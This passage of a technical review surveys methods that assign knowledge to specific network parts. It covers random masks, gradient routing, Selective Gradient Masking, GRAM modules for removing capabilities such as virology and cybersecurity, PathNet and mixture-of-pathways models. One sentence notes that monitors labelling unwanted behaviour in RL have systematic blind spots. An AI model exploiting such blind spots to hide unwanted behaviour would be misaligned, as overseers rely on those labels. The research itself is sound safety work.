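Random masks reduce interference but do not eliminate it. Each task keeps 400 neurons per layer, and two tasks share about 80 by chance. A task uses a weight between the hidden layers only if its mask keeps the neurons at both ends, so each task uses 4% of these weights. Over 100 tasks, about four tasks use each of these weights, and about 20 use each weight from the input. With random masks alone, average accuracy was 97.1% after ten tasks but 61.4% after 100.

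Masse and colleagues therefore combined the masks with stabilisation, which penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks need:

total loss = loss on the current task + c Σₖ Ωₖ (θₖ − θₖ′)²

Here θₖ is a weight, θₖ′ is its value after the earlier tasks, Ωₖ is its estimated importance for those tasks, and c is a constant. They estimated importance with two existing methods, synaptic intelligence (SI) and elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The table shows average accuracy in per cent after 100 tasks. The ImageNet tasks each had ten categories and shared the same ten output neurons, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

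| Design | Digits, SI | Digits, EWC | ImageNet, SI | ImageNet, EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation only | 82.3 | 70.8 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| With a task label as extra input | 89.6 | 87.3 | 42.7 | 44.4 |
| With a task label and five modules | 93.1 | 91.4 | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| With a random mask for each task | 95.4 | 95.4 | 50.7 | 52.4 |

A random mask identifies the task to the network, so the fair comparison is with the networks that received a task label. The masks still improved accuracy over those networks by 6 to 8 points. The five modules helped on digits but did slightly worse than the label alone on ImageNet. A network that learned each ImageNet task without having to retain the others averaged 56.5%, so the masks prevented most of the forgetting. However, they covered only the last two hidden layers. The earlier, convolutional layers were trained on other images and then frozen,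 so no forgetting could occur there.

Stabilisation and masks work well together because each makes up for a weakness in the other. As tasks accumulate, stabilisation makes more weights hard to change, which leaves little room for new tasks, but masks keep many weights lightly used. While the network learned the hundredth digit task, the weights between its hidden layers moved nearly seven times as far with masks as without them. But when Masse and colleagues multiplied each weight's movement by its importance, the total with masks was only about a sixth as large, so most of the movement was in weights that earlier tasks hardly needed.

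The advantage of random masks was larger for tasks that conflict. An LSTM learned 20 tasks from neuroscience, some requiring an eye movement towards a stimulus and others requiring one away from it. Its average accuracy was 98.2% with random masks and SI, and 80.0% with a task label and SI.

Random masks require the task label even when the network is in use, whereas SupSup's learned masks can help identify the task. It is also unclear how much one task can benefit from another. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), a review, argues that overlapping masks let the network use what it learned on one task for others. Masse and colleagues think their method probably doesn't support this in its current form, because nothing directs a new task to the neurons that would be useful for it.

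A network can also learn such a division by itself if it is trained on the tasks together. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a network that learned two tasks from mixed examples and assigned different hidden neurons to each. When it was trained on one task after the other, it forgot the first. Setting the gates by hand to favour each neuron in one task and suppress it in the other prevented the forgetting.

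### Limiting which weights an example may change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, assign places by controlling the backward pass. Every part of the network helps to compute the output, but a mask blocks some of the gradients, and the mask depends on the training example. For a layer with activations h, they compute

output = m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h)

where "stop" leaves a value unchanged but prevents gradients from passing through it. The output is h whatever the mask m is. If m is 1 for a neuron, the example can change the weights that feed it. If m is 0, it cannot.

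In a small example, a layer has two regions, A and B, of one neuron each. Their activations are ax and bx, and the layer's output is y = ax + bx. With x = 2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, the output is 1.5. The loss is ½(y − 2.5)², where 2.5 is the target. Its slope is −1 with respect to y and −1 × 2 = −2 with respect to each weight. With a step size of 0.1, an ordinary update adds 0.2 to both weights. If the designer routes this example to B, only b changes.

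| | Before | After an ordinary update | After an update routed to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight a | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Weight b | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Output of the whole layer | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Output with B removed | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The layer learns faster with the ordinary update, but some of what it learned stays in region A after region B is removed. With the routed update, removing B removes everything the layer learned from the example.

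The same layer illustrates what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose routed updates continue until b reaches 0.75 and y reaches 2.5. If the network is then trained on a similar but unlabelled example, an ordinary update could change both weights. But B already produces the right output, so the error and its gradient are zero, and A learns nothing. If the designer had deleted the labelled examples from the training data instead of routing them, A would have learned the task from the unlabelled ones.

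Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on a network that compresses each MNIST image into 32 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, and added an L1 penalty to discourage unnecessary activity. A second decoder, trained to reconstruct all ten digits from the half meant for 5 to 9, succeeded only with 5 to 9. This is better evidence that the digits were separated than the first decoder's behaviour, because the second decoder could have learned to use any trace of 0 to 4 in that half.

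They then trained a language model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, 20% of which mentioned a forest, trees or woodland. They added extra neurons, routed selected words in those stories to them and deleted the neurons after training. When some of the forest stories were unlabelled, this removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of the training data (data filtering) did, but it also made the model worse at predicting the other stories. When every forest story was labelled, the model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to relearning.

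The experiment also included DEMix, an earlier design with a separate MLP module for each domain. Deleting the forest module removed the model's ability on forest stories only when all of those stories had labels. Unlabelled stories passed only through the other module, so the forest module could not learn from them.

Gradient routing also worked with scarce labels in a small game where an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost. Cloud and colleagues routed the labelled episodes to one of two modules, depending on which the agent had reached, and then used only the diamond module. With labels for 5% of the squares, gradient routing did about as well as other methods that had six times as many labels.

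### Selective Gradient Masking

Blocking gradients at activations leaves a gap. An example cannot change the weights that lead into a protected neuron, but it can still change the weights that lead out of it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, closed this gap with Selective Gradient Masking, which calculates all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. They reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for the knowledge they planned to remove. Examples fell into three groups:

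| Training example | Parts active in the forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted knowledge | All | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as general knowledge | All except the reserved parts | General weights only |

Turning the reserved parts off for some general examples prepares the model to work without them.

The main test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The aim was to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter left out only articles classified as biology, while a strict filter also left out those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Labeling whole articles is imperfect because an article about a drug or a naturalist may contain biology.

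At any given level of general knowledge, Selective Gradient Masking removed more knowledge of biology than either filter. On the related subjects, the final model did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It therefore kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry, while learning less biology from articles on those subjects than the weakly filtered model did.

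Training this way was less efficient, since an ordinary model needed 5% to 6% less compute to reach the same loss on general subjects. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on those subjects because all their training was on the remaining text.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how quickly further training restored the lost knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model did.

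| Method | Steps to recover | Biology text used, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Later unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tunes a trained model to corrupt its internal representations of unwanted text. The model's quick recovery of the knowledge suggests that it was still in the weights. Some of Selective Gradient Masking's resistance to recovery may come from the model being slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early, so that both had the same loss on general subjects, and the two recovery curves met in the later steps.

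### Leakage from unlabelled text

To measure how much unlabelled text teaches the general weights, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They defined leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data

For one model with 64 million parameters, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the reserved parts were deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on English text plus 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage under data filtering is 100% by definition, because the model learns from every unlabelled example as usual.

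Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as the unlabelled share rose to 40%. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. The gradients of a trained model are consistent with absorption. Even without masking, Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than English text did.

These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting part of a network can make it give extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if much of the knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in most of their experiments by adjusting the output scores, but not when they measured leakage. Spanish and English also have different vocabularies, so they are probably easier to separate than biology and chemistry.

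The separation reduced performance here too. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the final model was about as good at English as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training.

### Several removable modules in one model

Companies may want to give different users access to different capabilities. With data filtering, every combination requires its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained one model from which they could remove several capabilities independently. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules beside the main MLP in every layer:

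output = core(h) + Σᵢ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(h)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module was a tenth of the width of the core. The general training data came to 16 billion tokens, and each special domain had about 40 million. Training worked as follows:

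1. For a batch of general text, run the core and update it. In 20% of cases, also turn on and update one random module, so that the core learns to work alongside the modules.
2. For a batch from a special domain, run the core together with that domain's module. Always update the module, and update the core half of the time.
3. After training, turn on the modules a user may access and leave the others off.

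Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training, its ratio on virology is 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for capabilities the model should keep and as low as possible for those it should lose.

In a smaller test with four topics of children's stories, GRAM's average ratio was 0.95 on topics it kept, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On general stories, the ratios were 0.94 and 0.96, respectively. For one removed topic, stories about a deadline, the ratio fell to 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

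The 800-million-parameter model also closely matched the filtered models in what it kept and lost. Training five filtered models, one with only general knowledge and four with one special domain each, took five times as much compute as GRAM's single run. GRAM made the active MLP layers at most 10% larger. Roland and colleagues could also turn on all four modules together without losing performance, although they had never trained the model that way.

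They then fine-tuned the reduced models on about half a million tokens from each removed domain. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on unwanted text, lost most of its effect.

A simpler fixed-location design did as well as GRAM when every document had a label. Roland and colleagues trained the core on general text only, froze it, and trained a separate LoRA correction for each special domain. However, performance generally fell when they turned on several LoRA corrections at once, but not when they turned on several of GRAM's modules. GRAM also handled missing labels better. With only half of the data labeled, the ratio for removed domains was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA.

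Both designs performed similarly to data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective as the models grew. However, Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. GRAM's performance on virology was also unusually high at 5 billion parameters, which they attribute to its settings. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning. It routes updates into small adapters on a frozen pretrained model. The monitors that label unwanted behaviour have systematic blind spots.

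### How a capability can end up elsewhere

A capability assigned to certain weights can still spread to others. In GRAM, half of the batches from each special domain update the core as well as the module. Roland and colleagues chose this setting because a module learns its domain better when the core can also adapt, but the setting also lets the core learn some of the domain knowledge, which then remains after the module is removed. Unlabeled examples can have the same effect in all these methods.

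The network can also learn much of a task from other tasks' data. The filtered model still scored 0.65 on stories about a deadline without having trained on any. Predicting such stories mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English. Virology likewise overlaps with general biology, so knowledge that both subjects need cannot be confined to the part of the network assigned to one of them.

Other abilities may also come to depend on the assigned part. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage was not specific to biology. Biology was more affected than general text only after 32 steps of fine-tuning on general text and brief retraining on two biology texts.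 The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above on general text.

A designer therefore knows which weights are in a module but still has to test what the module does. The removal tests used for sub-networks found after training also apply here, preferably with an attempt to retrain the missing ability. Roland and colleagues do not yet know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation. Shilov and colleagues point out that a user can still supply knowledge in a prompt after it has been removed from the weights.

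### Letting training choose the place

A fixed assignment can waste capacity or separate tasks that would benefit from sharing. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017), in *PathNet*, kept the idea of modules but let a search choose among them. Each layer of their network contains 10 to 20 modules, and a path may use only a few modules per layer. The search works like this:

1. Generate 64 random paths.
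2. Pick two paths, train each briefly by gradient descent, and compare their performance.
3. Replace the worse path with a slightly altered copy of the better one, and repeat.
4. At the end of the task, freeze the weights on the best path and reset all the others.
5. Start again with new paths for the next task. They can include frozen modules.

The version for video games compared many paths in parallel, and the first game's path always stayed active during the second.

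Fernando and colleagues included two controls without a search. In one, each task had its own fixed path of the maximum size, trained from scratch. In the other, they kept training the first task's path on the second task. The table shows how many rounds of training (generations) it took to learn two tasks, each of which involved telling two handwritten digits apart. For the games, it shows performance over the course of training on the second game, relative to learning from scratch.

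| Method | Digits: generations for both tasks | Atari games | Three-dimensional mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fixed paths | 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One fixed path, trained further | 229 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| PathNet | 167 | 1.33 | 1.26 |

The search reduced the training time for digits by 14% compared with separate fixed paths. Forced sharing, in which training continued on the same path, was slower than starting afresh. The number of shared modules did not predict the speed-up. Fernando and colleagues interpret this as a sign that PathNet shares modules only when sharing helps.

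The evidence from games is weaker. The Atari figures come from the best run for each pair of games, selected from 243 combinations of settings for PathNet but only 45 for the controls. One pair, River Raid followed by Robotank, scored 6.86 with PathNet and 4.75 with further training. Without that pair, the averages fall to 1.17 for PathNet and 1.05 for further training. In the mazes, one of six pairs scored 2.95 with PathNet. Without that pair, PathNet averages 0.93, slightly worse than both controls.

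PathNet also beat the fixed path in two of the three mazes when it learned them from scratch. Some of its benefit may therefore come from trying many paths instead of reusing modules. Fernando and colleagues say that more work is needed to establish to what extent PathNet is better than fixed paths.

*PackNet* (2017) uses pruning to assign weights to each task. After the network learns the first task, pruning removes the weights least important to it. The remaining weights are frozen, the removed ones become available for the second task, and the procedure repeats. The weights assigned to a task therefore depend on both their importance scores and how many weights earlier tasks have left free. Unlike Piggyback, the method can change weights in every layer, which the paper describes as necessary to match separately trained networks. The paper reports little loss in performance on earlier tasks,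 both in compact networks and in the large VGG-16.

### When mixed-size modules form stable pathways

In a mixture-of-experts network, a small network called the router decides how much each module, or expert, contributes to the output. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (Cook, Akarca and colleagues, 2025) found that giving experts different sizes was not enough to make the small ones reliably handle easy tasks and the large ones hard tasks.

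Their networks learned 82 short tasks of the kind neuroscientists use to test memory and decision-making. Each of three layers contained an expert with 16 neurons, an expert with 32 and a connection that skipped the computation altogether. Cook and colleagues trained 20 networks from different random starts and measured the complexity of the route each one used for each task:

complexity = average over time of Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ²

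where wⱼ is the router's weight on expert j and sⱼ is the number of neurons in that expert. Using only the larger expert in a layer adds 1,024 to the complexity, using only the smaller one adds 256, and skipping adds nothing. They then calculated how closely the networks agreed about which tasks needed complex routes.

| Training | Average correlation between networks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 |
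| With a cost for complex routes | 0.15 |
| With that cost divided by the error on each task | 0.71 |
| With expert dropout as well | 0.51 |

Dividing the penalty for complex routes by the network's error on a task keeps the penalty small while the network does badly on that task and makes it large once the network does well. Expert dropout randomly turns off experts that contribute less than 10% of a layer's output, so the network learns not to rely on them.

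Without dropout, the networks depended on experts that appeared almost unused. Blocking every expert with a routing weight below 2.5% cut accuracy from 98.2% to about 16%. Strong dropout made the pathways more self-sufficient, so blocking experts with low weights reduced accuracy only from about 86% to between 74% and 78%. But strong dropout also made the networks about 12 points less accurate before any blocking.

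The final networks, which Cook and colleagues call Mixture-of-Pathways models, also used more distinct combinations of experts for different groups of tasks. The correlations are harder to interpret because they compare complexity, which training also penalises. A high correlation shows that the networks use more computation for the same tasks, but they could still use different experts in different layers. The dropout test is stronger evidence of a pathway because it checks whether the chosen experts are enough for the task.

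### Found, learned and fixed locations compared

| | Found after training | Learned during training | Fixed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Pruning masks, contribution scores | PathNet, PackNet, Mixture-of-Pathways | Separate modules, random masks, gradient routing |
| When the location is set | When the search ends | As the network learns each task | Before the first update |
| Labels needed | Examples of the task for the search | The identity of each task | Task identity for modules and random masks; labels on at least some examples for gradient routing |
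| Sharing between tasks | Whatever ordinary training produced | Tasks can reuse useful parts | Modules share only the layers outside them; random masks overlap by chance; gradient routing usually keeps a common core |
| Interference | The search does nothing to prevent it | PathNet and PackNet freeze earlier tasks' weights | Low between modules; random masks need stabilisation; labelled examples cannot change protected weights |
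| Removability | Other tasks may suffer, and other routes may remain | Later tasks may depend on the removed part | Gradient routing is designed for removal, but related knowledge may remain |
| Is the location known? | Only as the result of a search, which needs testing | The modules or weights are recorded, but their function needs testing | The assigned weights are known, but their function needs testing |

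Masse and colleagues tested random masks, five modules and Hard Attention to Task, a method that learns its gates, on the same tasks. On the 100 digit tasks, learned gates reached 93.0%, and random masks with SI reached 95.8% after the same amount of training. Random masks alone scored 61.4% in the main experiment, which used a different amount of training, so the combination's advantage did not come from choosing neurons at random. Masse and colleagues suggest that learned gates might also improve with stabilisation.

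Fernando et al. directly compared learned paths with fixed ones, but their search over settings was uneven. Cloud et al., Shilov et al. and Roland et al. each compared gradient routing with data filtering and with later unlearning. In all three, gradient routing did better than filtering when labels were missing or unreliable.

The comparison between fixed and found locations is inferred from separate papers. RMU and MaxEnt fine-tune a whole model, so their failure does not show that deleting a well-chosen sub-network would also fail. Cloud and colleagues cite a study in which models quickly relearned a concept after pruning removed it, and suggest that the search may have missed part of the relevant sub-network. That study used different models and a different retraining procedure, so its results cannot be compared with theirs.

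A direct test would be to train two models on the same data, one with gradient routing and one without. Researchers would delete the assigned part from the first model, then use the best available search to find a sub-network of equal size in the second and delete that. They would then compare how much performance on other tasks drops and how much retraining it takes to restore the missing ability. A third model, trained on filtered data, would show how much of the ability comes from general knowledge.
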